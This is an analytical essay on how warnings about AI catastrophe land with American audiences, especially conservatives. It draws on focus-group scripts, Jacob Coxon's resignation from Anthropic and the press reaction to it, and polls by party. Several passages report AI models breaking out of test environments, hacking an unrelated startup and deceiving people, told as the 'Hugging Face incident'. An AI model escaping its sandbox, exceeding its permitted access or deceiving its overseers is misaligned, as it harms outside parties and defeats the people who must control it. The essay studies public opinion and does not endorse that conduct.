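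Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. If the people in charge of the most capable systems overlook such signs, that is a reason to worry about what they will overlook next time. A conservative who distrusts Silicon Valley may find this account of human failure easier to believe than a story about a machine with plans of its own.

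A guest should also mention the loosened safeguards. Otherwise a caller will point out that OpenAI told its models to hack, and the guest will look as if he had been hiding it. He can truthfully reply that OpenAI asked the models to solve a hacking test in a closed environment, but they attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test.

### What changed in August

For the second round, held on August 13 and 20, Engagious removed Musk, Altman and Amodei from the script and added a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect", with participants no longer dismissing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. The firm says it had not expected to need a real example, which makes its finding slightly more credible because it wasn't looking for this result.

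Engagious says the timing was lucky because the full extent of the incident came to light between the two rounds. But the outline was public before the first round. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) covered it on July 22, six days before the July groups met. OpenAI added details on July 28 and 29, the same days as those groups, and published its full technical report on August 26, after the last August group had finished.

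So the script changed more than the news did. This makes Engagious's explanation more believable, because participants who had never heard of the incident can't have changed their minds by reading about it. Most participants still hadn't heard of it about a month after it was reported around the world, which should also worry anyone who expects events to persuade people.

The August participants kept bringing up films and television: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive*, and some episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks this may be because the new script included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. The incident may have prompted these comparisons even without that admission. A reporter for Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's report to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

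It is probably wise to admit the resemblance to films, since listeners will think of it anyway. But the speaker can't choose which film they think of. The researchers' fear is quite close to *2001*, in which a ship's computer kills astronauts who threaten its mission, but much less like *Maximum Overdrive*, in which lorries start hunting people after a comet passes.

### From jobs to a kill switch

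The sequence that Engagious recommends after both rounds has four parts:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the Hugging Face incident, told as a story of a model that escapes, hacks others and deceives.
3. Future dangers: people who use AI to cause a catastrophe, people who use it to control others, and AI that threatens humanity by itself.
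4. Remedies: six specific measures, which the government needs to take because the companies don't take safety seriously.

The order of the future dangers looks sensible. It starts with human villains, whom everybody can picture, and leaves the machine without a master until last. (In Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, weapons of mass destruction likewise did better than existential risk.)

Engagious says the whole sequence works with men and women of both ideologies. It doesn't report trying the parts in another order, so the results don't show whether a guest should begin with jobs. A guest with ten minutes on talk radio can't get through all four parts. If most of the persuasion came from the incident, it may be better to open with that and leave out data centres.

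In July, the script's list of present problems included the argument that AI is making people dumber. It fell flat because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though they did worry about its effect on children's education and development. In August, "AI is dehumanizing" replaced it and scored much better. The new wording puts the blame on the technology rather than the listener. Liberals liked it slightly more than conservatives did, though one might have expected the reverse given how much Miller and the pope have said about human dignity.

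Under the six remedies, the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and AI companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

Conservatives accepted government regulation "grudgingly". In both rounds they preferred the specific measures to the idea of "more regulation", because they mistrust bureaucracy. Many Americans who dislike government in general like most of the particular things it does, a pattern political scientists noticed in the 1960s.

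The word "regulation" doesn't always put conservatives off, however. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among Republicans in the Future of Life Institute's poll, and the Institute for Family Studies describes Trump voters in Republican states as more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies. In those surveys people chose among policies or candidates, while the focus groups had time to talk about who would do the regulating. Callers to Glenn Beck's show also have time to talk, so a guest there can describe a regulation without using the word. Few callers would argue against a rule like "If your AI breaks into somebody else's computers, you should have to report it."

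Some liberals had doubts too, expecting companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly. One woman raised a question that a conservative could also have asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

Soares and ControlAI want a ban on building superintelligence. None of the six measures would impose one, so support for the package is not evidence of support for a ban. The kill switch comes closest to addressing the problem of control, though Soares would say it fails once a system has copied itself somewhere its owners can't reach.

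### The China objection

At Miller's conference, the threat of Chinese dominance hardly moved the nationalist speakers. Engagious raised the subject with people who had less of a stake in the argument, and conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, above all China, would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some of the conservative men also feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same.

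This is the standard argument for racing ahead, but most of the men who raised it supported a binding international agreement instead. Max Tegmark and Miller had hoped conservatives would reason this way. Only "some" of the men in a few focus groups raised the argument, so "most" of them could be three people, and it would be rash to build a strategy on them. Still, their response suggests that a guest could answer a caller who brings up China by agreeing that America shouldn't bind only itself, then asking what it would take to bind both countries.

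### The optimists' script

Engagious also played its groups a script for the other side, about the benefits AI might bring. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, long life, food and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use, and they didn't accept it as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

This agrees with the survey by Toscano and Stone, in which Marc Andreessen's effusive praise of AI did worse than Altman's more modest statement. Optimists might do better to promise a cheaper blood test than an end to disease.

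The test may also have favored the safety script. Engagious explains how it improved that script between rounds but doesn't mention improving the opposing one. Its list of weak claims also doesn't include the argument about beating China, which some conservative men already had in mind. A good opponent on a conservative show would open with that argument.

### How much credit the incident deserves

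Besides the incident, the August script differed from the July script by admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction and by replacing "dumber" with "dehumanizing". Either change could have made participants friendlier to what came later. Engagious may also have recruited less sceptical people in August.

The firm's topline gives no sample sizes or dial scores, so we can't tell how big a "sizable" effect was. Its other groups are small. The two in North Carolina had 12 people in total, and two in Georgia had 13, according to Michigan Public's *We watched 2 focus groups of Georgia swing voters* (2026). If the AI groups were similar, about 12 conservatives would have heard each script. If 4 of 12 found catastrophe plausible in July and 8 of another 12 did in August, the share would have doubled, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five.

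Focus groups can't give population estimates either. A dozen participants may differ from conservatives in general, and the topline doesn't describe how Engagious recruited them. The claim that the narrative works with both conservatives and liberals therefore applies only to the people in those groups.

Engagious doesn't say who paid for the tests, and no group appears to have said publicly that it commissioned them. Engagious' *We solve messaging challenges* describes the firm's business as developing "winning messages" and coaching people on what to say. The AI tests look like that kind of job, because Engagious looked for the best case for safety rules and treated disbelief in catastrophe as a place where the messaging "fell short". The most likely client is a group that wants such rules, but that is a guess.

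Such a client would have good reason to want accurate results, since misleading ones would waste its money, but less reason to publish disappointing ones. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public with their message about AI risk, while industry insiders promote the accusation that people who warn about AI are running a paid influence campaign. A guest who cites these dial tests on a conservative show should expect to be asked who funded them, and won't be able to answer.

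The explanation could still be right. Rethink Priorities found that people who reject the statement on extinction commonly say AI isn't yet a threat. Describing a real break-in answers that objection directly, which quoting three executives' opinions doesn't do. Engagious has a good hypothesis that still needs testing.

### An experiment to isolate the effect

Researchers could recruit conservatives and liberals online and randomly assign each person to one of four versions of the same script. One version would contain the executives' warnings, one the Hugging Face incident, one both, and one neither, with neutral passages of the same length replacing whatever was left out. Everything else would stay the same, including the line about Hollywood. The version with both is worth including because the incident might make the warnings more believable.

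The main question would be whether people now think an AI catastrophe is plausible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions, by the usual 5% standard, each needs roughly

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

people, where *p* is the average share who say yes and *d* is the difference. Suppose the share is 40% with the warnings and 50% with the incident. Then *p* is 0.45, *d* is 0.10, and *n* comes to about 400. A 20-point difference would take only about 100 people per version, and a 5-point difference about 1,600.

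The experiment needs 3,200 people, with 400 conservatives and 400 liberals for each of the four versions. That is a realistic size, since the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post about the trial on a forum for effective altruists, reports that people read about different harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act, and that human extinction came last with 14 out of 100. The trial compared kinds of harm, so it doesn't show whether a real incident would have raised that score.

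Researchers could also use the same 3,200 people to test whether the incident works better on conservatives than on liberals. Pooling the two versions that contain the incident and the two that don't would put 800 conservatives and 800 liberals in each group. That is enough to detect a 10-point difference in the incident's effect on conservatives and liberals, provided the effect is about the same with and without the executives.

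The survey should also ask about several other risks so that participants can't guess its purpose. At the end, it should ask whether they already knew of the incident, because those who did will have it in mind whichever script they hear. Half of each group could rate "more government regulation of AI" and the other half the six named measures, which would test the preference Engagious noticed among conservatives. Everyone could get a real link for writing to their representative.

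A second survey a month later would show whether the effect lasts. If half the participants took it, the smallest difference between two versions that the researchers could reliably detect would rise from 10 points to about 14.

With another 800 people, the researchers could test a fifth version that describes the incident as a series of human mistakes, with no machine escaping or deceiving anyone. If conservatives found that version just as alarming, speakers could use it, and Marcus and Seth would have less reason to dispute it.

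## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the reaction on the right

Engagious finished its dial tests on August 20, 2026. Less than three weeks later, a huge audience read a warning about catastrophic AI risk from a researcher who had just quit an AI company, a kind of messenger the firm had not tested.

On the evening of Tuesday, September 8, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports his charge that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A self-improving AI would help design its own successors, so human engineers would no longer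 limit the pace of progress. Coxon expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" soon and said progress wasn't slowing.

Coxon's most alarming sentence described his colleagues' beliefs. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, quotes him as writing that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Other writers soon changed the claim. The celebrity news site TMZ presented it as Coxon's own belief about what would, rather than could, happen without regulation. The conservative site RedState summarised the warning as a threat "within a decade", which allows about six more years than Coxon did. Listeners who heard about the posts second-hand may therefore have heard a different claim.

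The posts spread faster than anything else campaigners have managed. The Associated Press put their reach at more than 100 million people overnight, and paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views by September 13. That was 28 times the roughly 6 million views for Jan Leike's announcement when he left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint. X counts a view when it shows someone a post, and it can count the same person several times, so fewer than 169 million people saw the posts. At the price ControlAI assumes for YouTube advertising, that many impressions would cost it about $1.5 million.

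Obsolete remarks that Coxon said nothing new to people who work on AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Engagious had found that a real break-in made catastrophe more believable to its small groups, and the response to Coxon fits that finding. The response could equally fit a simpler explanation, that a blunt sentence from a departing employee makes a good story.

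Coxon's colleagues drew more attention to his resignation. By 12:30 a.m. in California, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had called Coxon correct and said the company had no plan yet. According to paddo, the company's alignment lead also put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and released a plan under which the company would keep building.

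Anderson Cooper of CNN interviewed Coxon the next day. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reports that he said today's AI was no threat to civilization, but that the speed of its improvement frightened him. His careful answer matches the researchers' argument, which concerns systems more capable than people. TMZ presented it as reassuring, telling readers that they could "breathe a bit easier".

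### What giving up money proves

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his stock options would have vested, the point at which he would have earned the right to keep them. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports this from Coxon's interview with Axios. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so the options might soon have been worth a great deal.

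People trust a warning more when it costs the speaker something, because a person who is only pretending has little reason to pay. A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose a listener can imagine three kinds of person behind the posts: an employee whom the work itself had frightened, a promoter trying to make AI sound powerful, and a committed campaigner who had feared AI all along. She starts out thinking each equally likely. She also guesses that a frightened employee would give up his options 20% of the time, a promoter 1% of the time, and a campaigner 20% of the time. Once she learns that he gave them up, the chance that he is a frightened employee is

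0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 49%.

The chance that he is a promoter drops from 33% to about 2%, and the chance that he is a campaigner also rises to 49%. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. His sacrifice is good evidence that he isn't motivated by greed, but it is almost no evidence against zeal, because people who believe in a cause often give things up for it.

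This distinction matters because a frightened employee brings information that a campaigner doesn't. If somebody joins an AI company without strong views and leaves terrified, what he saw there presumably changed his mind, so his fear is evidence about the company for listeners who can't see inside it. It is much weaker evidence if he was already terrified when he joined, though he may still be right. The headline on the Associated Press story in Fortune describes Coxon as quitting "in alarm at what he saw", which is the first case.

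Coxon's sacrifice is also not evidence about whether superintelligence would be hard to control, since sincere people make mistakes about technology as often as anyone else. The Associated Press story lists what Coxon says superhuman systems will be able to do, but doesn't explain why they would use those abilities against people. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Glenn Beck's show likewise gave the audience a credible witness without the argument.

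### From alarm to suspicion

The conservative news sites RedState and Townhall published their first stories about Coxon four minutes apart on the afternoon of September 9. RedState ran *The Chilling Threat for Humanity Quietly Spreading Inside Silicon Valley’s AI Labs* (Weiss, 2026), and Townhall ran *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (Charles, 2026). Neither headline casts doubt on Coxon. Both sites belong to Townhall Media, part of a company that also owns conservative and Christian talk radio stations, so the two stories are better evidence about one publisher than about the right as a whole.

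Townhall's tone changed within a day. On September 10 it published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), whose full headline adds that the story "Just Got a Lot More Complicated". The site's topic labels show the change more clearly than the headlines do. Townhall had filed Charles's story under Big Tech, cyberattack and cybersecurity, among other subjects, but filed Bolt's under Bernie Sanders, Democrat Party and "AI fearmongering".

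Senator Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, had come out in support of Coxon on September 9 and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Many conservatives take Sanders's support for a position as a sign that their own side should avoid it. His support probably did Coxon some harm with Townhall's readers, but Bolt might have written much the same article without it, since journalists commonly turn to who a person is the day after they report what he said.

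Interest at Fox News Radio stayed high. *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026) describes a September 11 podcast episode in which the media critic Howie Kurtz discussed Coxon. The description lists Coxon ahead of Vice President Vance's appearance at the Republican midterm convention and President Trump's proposal to send every adult American $5,000, although AI catastrophe rarely gets listed above either man.

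Three days later Will Cain discussed the motives behind the warnings with two guests, the Fox columnist David Marcus and the radio host Rich Zeoli. The show notes, FOX News Radio's *They Say AI Could Destroy Humanity. Are They Lying?* (2026), raise two possibilities, that the industry figures issuing warnings knew something the public didn't, or that the warnings were "a coordinated effort to consolidate control". In the notes, the show also promises to identify who gains "by turning the public against one of the biggest tech breakthroughs in our lifetime".

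A chief executive can honestly fear what he is building and also see that a new law would hurt his rivals more than it hurts him. But the suspicion that a company wants to control the AI market fits badly with the suspicion that it wants to stop AI. A company that wants to control the market needs customers, and frightening the public away from AI is an odd way to get them.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

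The Associated Press story mentions the older version of this charge, that companies talk about the threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon had anticipated it and wrote in his posts, "This is not a marketing stunt."

Coxon had some good evidence for that. He had accused his own employer of irresponsibility just before it hoped to sell shares, and he had left without his stock options. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for corporate communications staff, treats the affair as a disaster for Anthropic. It argues that the employees who publicly agreed with Coxon did more damage than his departure, because the company had built its identity on safety and could no longer control what that meant.

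But a warning can work as advertising even if nobody intends it to. Coxon said these systems would soon "revolutionize any field overnight", which an investor who doesn't share his fears could read as a reason to buy shares. His sincerity counters the accusation that he was lying, but it doesn't prevent this effect.

A newer version of the charge concerns regulation. When Cooper asked whether the companies' calls for new laws were just "lip service", Coxon replied that the companies were "begging to be regulated". CNN's audience may have found that reassuring, but it would sound very suspicious to a listener who distrusts Silicon Valley, because established companies often like rules that small competitors can't afford. If a testing requirement cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic could easily pay it, while a start-up with ten employees would have to close.

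The companies' begging for laws also has an innocent explanation. Each company fears that if it slows down by itself, a less careful rival will take the lead. Only a rule that binds all of them removes that fear, and only a government can make one. Companies would ask for laws under either explanation, so the asking doesn't help a listener choose between them.

A suspicious listener can learn more from the details of a proposal. A costly licence that current leaders receive automatically would protect them. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders promised to propose would hurt them, and so would ControlAI's. Amodei can't defend himself by pointing to such a ban, since he agreed with most of the warning and kept building. paddo concludes that Amodei and Coxon never disagreed about the facts, only about what to do. The listener may take their ready agreement as a sign that they are on the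 same side.

### Or a movement?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has tried for decades to build machines with human-level intelligence, made a different accusation on September 15. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he says he more or less believed the story until his son looked into it. He now thinks Coxon, whom he calls a "long-time AGI doomer", went to work for the big AI companies and later chose when to go public, with help from a network of effective altruists skilled at handling the press. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider preventing AI catastrophe a top priority. Goertzel is not a conservative commentator and does not want AI development stopped.

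Goertzel accuses Coxon of zeal, so the options Coxon lost don't rebut the accusation. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that he is technically able, with a silver medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad. If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon was already a believer, and the public was wrong to see him as a convert. That would make his resignation weaker evidence about what happens inside Anthropic.

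Even if Coxon feared AI before he joined Anthropic, his account wouldn't be worthless. He would still have seen things there that outsiders don't, and he might have found the engineers more careful than he expected. Hubinger's statement that the company had no plan yet doesn't depend on Coxon's past. A sceptic can reply that Hubinger comes from the same circles, since he worked at Nate Soares's institute before he joined Anthropic. But for years hardly anyone outside those circles studied how to control AI, so excluding everyone connected to them would exclude most of the expert witnesses.

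A reasonable person could wonder whether campaigners had helped Coxon, because they do fund media projects and The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported in April that they were recruiting video creators. Obsolete too quickly dismisses the suspicions about him as conspiracy theories from "the usual suspects".

### The public relations firm

On September 24, Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, announced a story about Jacob Coxon. Its founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the announcement to the conservative forum Free Republic that night, under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*.

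Pirate Wires wrote that Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any third-party organisation. "Familiar sources" told its reporter that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, was booking his interviews. One source with "direct knowledge" said DEY. had booked Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

The second allegation is much more serious. Coxon might well have accepted a publicist's help after waking up to 100 million views and a flood of interview requests, in which case he would have been telling the truth if he had said beforehand that he was working with nobody. If the firm was already preparing interviews for Soares around Coxon's announcement, it must have known what Coxon was about to do. But a publicist had other reasons to find interviews for Soares that month, since AI systems had been breaking out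 of their test environments all summer and the first anniversary of Soares's book fell on September 16.

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon resigned and issued the warning | His public posts | Established |
| He gave up unvested options | His statement to Axios, which Goertzel repeats | Probably true, since even a critic accepts it |
| He denied working with any third party | Pirate Wires | Reported, without the date or exact words in the announcement |
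| DEY. booked his interviews | Unnamed sources, more than one | Alleged |
| DEY. booked Soares in advance | One unnamed source | Alleged, on thinner support |
| Campaigners planned or paid for the resignation | Inference from his connections | Unsupported |

Coxon's only response is a denial he made before the story came out. The Pirate Wires announcement includes no reply from him to the new allegations and no statement from DEY. If he made the denial on September 9 and the firm began work on the 10th, he did not lie, though he should have corrected the impression later. If the firm was already booking his interviews when he made the denial, he misled people.

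Other conservatives didn't wait for confirmation. On September 25, RedState published *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). The "receipts," slang for proof, were claims from Pirate Wires' unnamed sources. Sixteen days earlier, RedState had run a headline about a chilling threat to humanity, and now it put "whistleblower" in quotation marks.

Pirate Wires argued that Americans had an interest in knowing who was behind Coxon because they were deciding how to regulate a very powerful technology, partly because of him. That is a sensible reason, and it applies equally to the investors and companies on the other side. But the story is about how Coxon got on television, and even if all of it were true, it would not help answer whether anybody can control a superintelligence.

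### Trump's four statements

On September 14, the same day as Cain's programme, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Townhall had turned sceptical four days earlier, so Trump didn't start the doubts on the right, but he gave conservatives the strongest elite cue available. Trump voters who had been undecided about Coxon now knew where the president stood, but Beck and Steve Bannon, whom they might also trust, had both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

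Then the cue became harder to follow. On October 4 Trump announced a task force on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order of September 29 had told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any sort, so the task force's name doesn't show that Trump had come to share the researchers' main worry.

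In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

His tone changed a good deal in those two months, but his policy may not have changed much. In September he treated the danger as made up, and by November he was talking about managing it. Yet "bad elements" could mean fraud or hacking, and he didn't take back what he said about extinction in any of these statements. Wanting guardrails that must not slow the race with China is also compatible with opposing robust regulation, since both positions amount to light rules.

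The order of events doesn't show that Coxon changed the president's mind in either direction, because industry leaders were also issuing warnings that month and AI systems kept gaining unauthorized access. If a caller to a conservative radio show says that Trump called all this a hoax, the guest can still truthfully answer that Trump has since said AI's risks need careful management. The guest should not add that the president supports strict rules, because the caller may know what happened on November 19.

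### Did it backfire?

Coxon's public resignation would have backfired if it left conservatives less concerned about AI catastrophe, or less trusting of people who warn about it, than a quiet one would have. The headlines aren't enough to establish this, because they show only what a few editors and hosts thought their audiences would want, and audiences don't always agree with them. Sceptical segments also tell people about the claim. Someone who first heard of superintelligence on Cain's show learned that people who build AI say it could destroy humanity, even if Cain's guests persuaded her to doubt those people's motives.

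A fading effect can also easily look like a backfire. Suppose 50% of conservatives were worried about AI catastrophe on September 7, 58% on September 12, and 54% at the end of the month. Conservatives would still be more worried than before Coxon posted, but someone who looked only at the last two figures would conclude that the Pirate Wires story had ruined the campaign. A widening gap between the parties wouldn't prove a backfire either, since concern could rise among conservatives but rise faster among liberals.

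A pollster could get good evidence from a panel, which means questioning the same people repeatedly. If conservatives who followed the story in RedState became less worried between early and late September, while similar conservatives who missed it did not, that would suggest a backfire. Polls taken that month with fresh samples can show how worried people were, but not how Coxon affected their concern. The pollster should also ask about trust in Coxon separately from views on AI, because people might decide that he is a fraud and still think AI is dangerous, especially if they already distrusted the companies.

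Other messengers could lose credibility as a result. Soares was one of the few people explaining the whole argument on conservative shows, and Pirate Wires named him in a story about hidden coordination. The next employee who quits will also face questions about Coxon, even if she has never spoken to a publicist. A survey limited to concern about AI would not measure this loss of credibility.

### Saying it first

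If DEY. was helping Coxon, he could have said so on September 9. He could have written that a public relations firm was handling his interview requests, named whoever was paying it, and said that he had written the posts himself, if that was true.

This would have hurt him somewhat, because much of his appeal came from the impression that he was one frightened man acting alone, and a publicist undermines that impression. Bolt would have had more material for his story on September 10, and some conservatives would have stopped listening two weeks earlier than they did.

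It would also have left Pirate Wires with very little to report. Smith's headline depends on a contradiction between what Coxon said and what sources later claimed, and does not address whether his warning was true. Trial lawyers often reveal the worst fact about their own witness before the other side can, and psychologists who have tested this on mock juries generally find that it reduces the damage. Radio listeners have the same practical reasons as jurors to trust a speaker who volunteers an awkward fact.

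Even without a publicist, Coxon could have been more exact about his intentions. TMZ titled one clip of his CNN interview "Viral by accident", but wrote in the same article that he chose not to quit quietly because he wanted his resignation to do some good by spreading on social media. These can both be true, since he could have hoped for attention without expecting 100 million views, but a hostile host would quote them together as a contradiction.

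Researchers could test the value of disclosure with a fictional engineer, since participants may already have opinions about Coxon. They would randomly assign conservatives to read one of four texts: the engineer's warning alone, the warning with a note that a named firm is arranging his interviews, the warning followed by a report that he had hidden the firm's help, or an unrelated text. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 400 people per text, or 1,600 in all, by the same rule of thumb as for a test of the Engagious scripts. If the note reduced trust in the engineer only slightly and the report reduced it far more, disclosing the help early would protect engineers from a larger loss of trust later. If the note reduced trust as much as the report did, an engineer would do better to turn down the firm and arrange his own interviews.

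## What polls show about concern over AI catastrophe, by party and over time

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It has repeated the question since, so its results cover almost the whole period in which campaigners have taken the subject to mass audiences.

| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
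|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% |
| September 2026 | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Concern had slipped a little when YouGov (2023) asked again that November. A year later it was down to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* YouGov (2025) then found a rise from 37% in March to 43% in June, and by the following spring concern was almost as high as it had been three years earlier (YouGov, 2026).

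In a poll of about 1,100 people, chance can move the result roughly four points either way, which is too little to explain the dip in 2024 but more than enough to explain the difference between 46% and 45%. Perhaps people's initial fear faded as they got used to chatbots, and more capable systems then revived it, though we can't confirm that from the polls.

Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell among young adults and rose among older ones. In the second April 2023 poll, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Three years later the shares were 43% and 44%. Each age group contains only two or three hundred people, so any one of these figures could be off by about eight points, but a 17-point fall among the young and a 14-point rise among the old are hard to attribute to chance. Older people, who make up much of Glenn Beck's audience,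 used to be the least concerned age group and are now about average.

### Liberals moved and conservatives didn't

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives went from three points more likely than liberals to be concerned to 17 points less likely, almost entirely because concern rose among liberals.

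These are small groups, so it is worth checking whether chance could produce such a shift. A third of a typical YouGov sample is about 370 people, and for a group of that size the margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 370) ≈ 5 points.

Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which raises the margin to between six and seven points. The margin is about nine points for the gap between two such groups, and about 13 for a change in that gap from one poll to another. A 20-point shift is well outside all of these margins, but the one-point fall among conservatives is within the margin of error.

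So conservatives as a group haven't turned against the idea that AI might end humanity. But they are no more worried than they were before Beck and Steve Bannon put AI safety researchers on air, even though AI systems have since broken into real companies' computers. Their concern may have dipped in 2024 along with everybody else's and risen since, which a comparison of 2023 with 2026 wouldn't show.

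A rise in concern among liberals alone can raise the national figure. Liberals made up 27% of the sample when CBS News (2026) polled 2,059 adults in May, so a 19-point rise among them adds about five points to the national total. A conservative host therefore can't assume from a national rise that his own listeners are growing more afraid of AI.

The gap between the parties seems to have opened late. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes studies and reasoning tools, surveyed Americans on 16 worries about AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. All the demographic factors together explained only 8% of the variation in concern, and the only notable predictors were being a woman and being spiritual. The technical report, by Travis M., covers the same data.

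Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned when YouGov asked about extinction separately in April 2026, avoiding the risk that an average over 16 worries hides a disagreement about one of them. In that poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a difference well within the margin of error. Trump voters, at 47%, were about as worried as Republicans in general. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%, partly because 22% weren't sure.

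In April 2026, the gap between liberals and conservatives was probably somewhat wider than the gap between the parties, but most of the 17 points probably appeared between then and September.

### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI catastrophe in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reported the highest figure, with 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival".

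Quinnipiac also asked adults whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. People using AI worried 52% more, while 33% chose AI agents. This is consistent with the message tests, in which people found messages about weapons of mass destruction more compelling than messages about existential risk. But a researcher who talks about loss of control is still addressing the greater worry of a third of adults.

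Quinnipiac found that only 24% of adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Engagious had found that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei didn't persuade its conservative groups. Quinnipiac's figures suggest that a guest should be careful about quoting those men to any audience.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Republicans were about 30% of the CBS sample in May. If they were a similar share of Quinnipiac's, then even if every opponent was a Republican, about 70% of Republicans supported the standards or had no opinion.

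There was much less support for a halt. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, also reports that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the Future of Life Institute's poll a year earlier, 64% opposed superhuman AI, at least until somebody proves it safe. The difference may reflect the questions rather than a softening of opinion, because Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" AI and offered slowing down as a separate choice.

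YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows the widest party gap. In the September 18–21 survey for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

Some headlines about a Politico poll that month overstated its findings. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey, described this as fear. Two days later, Landymore (2026) appeared under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified, so a radio guest who repeats the last headline could easily be corrected.

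### Why the headline figures differ so much

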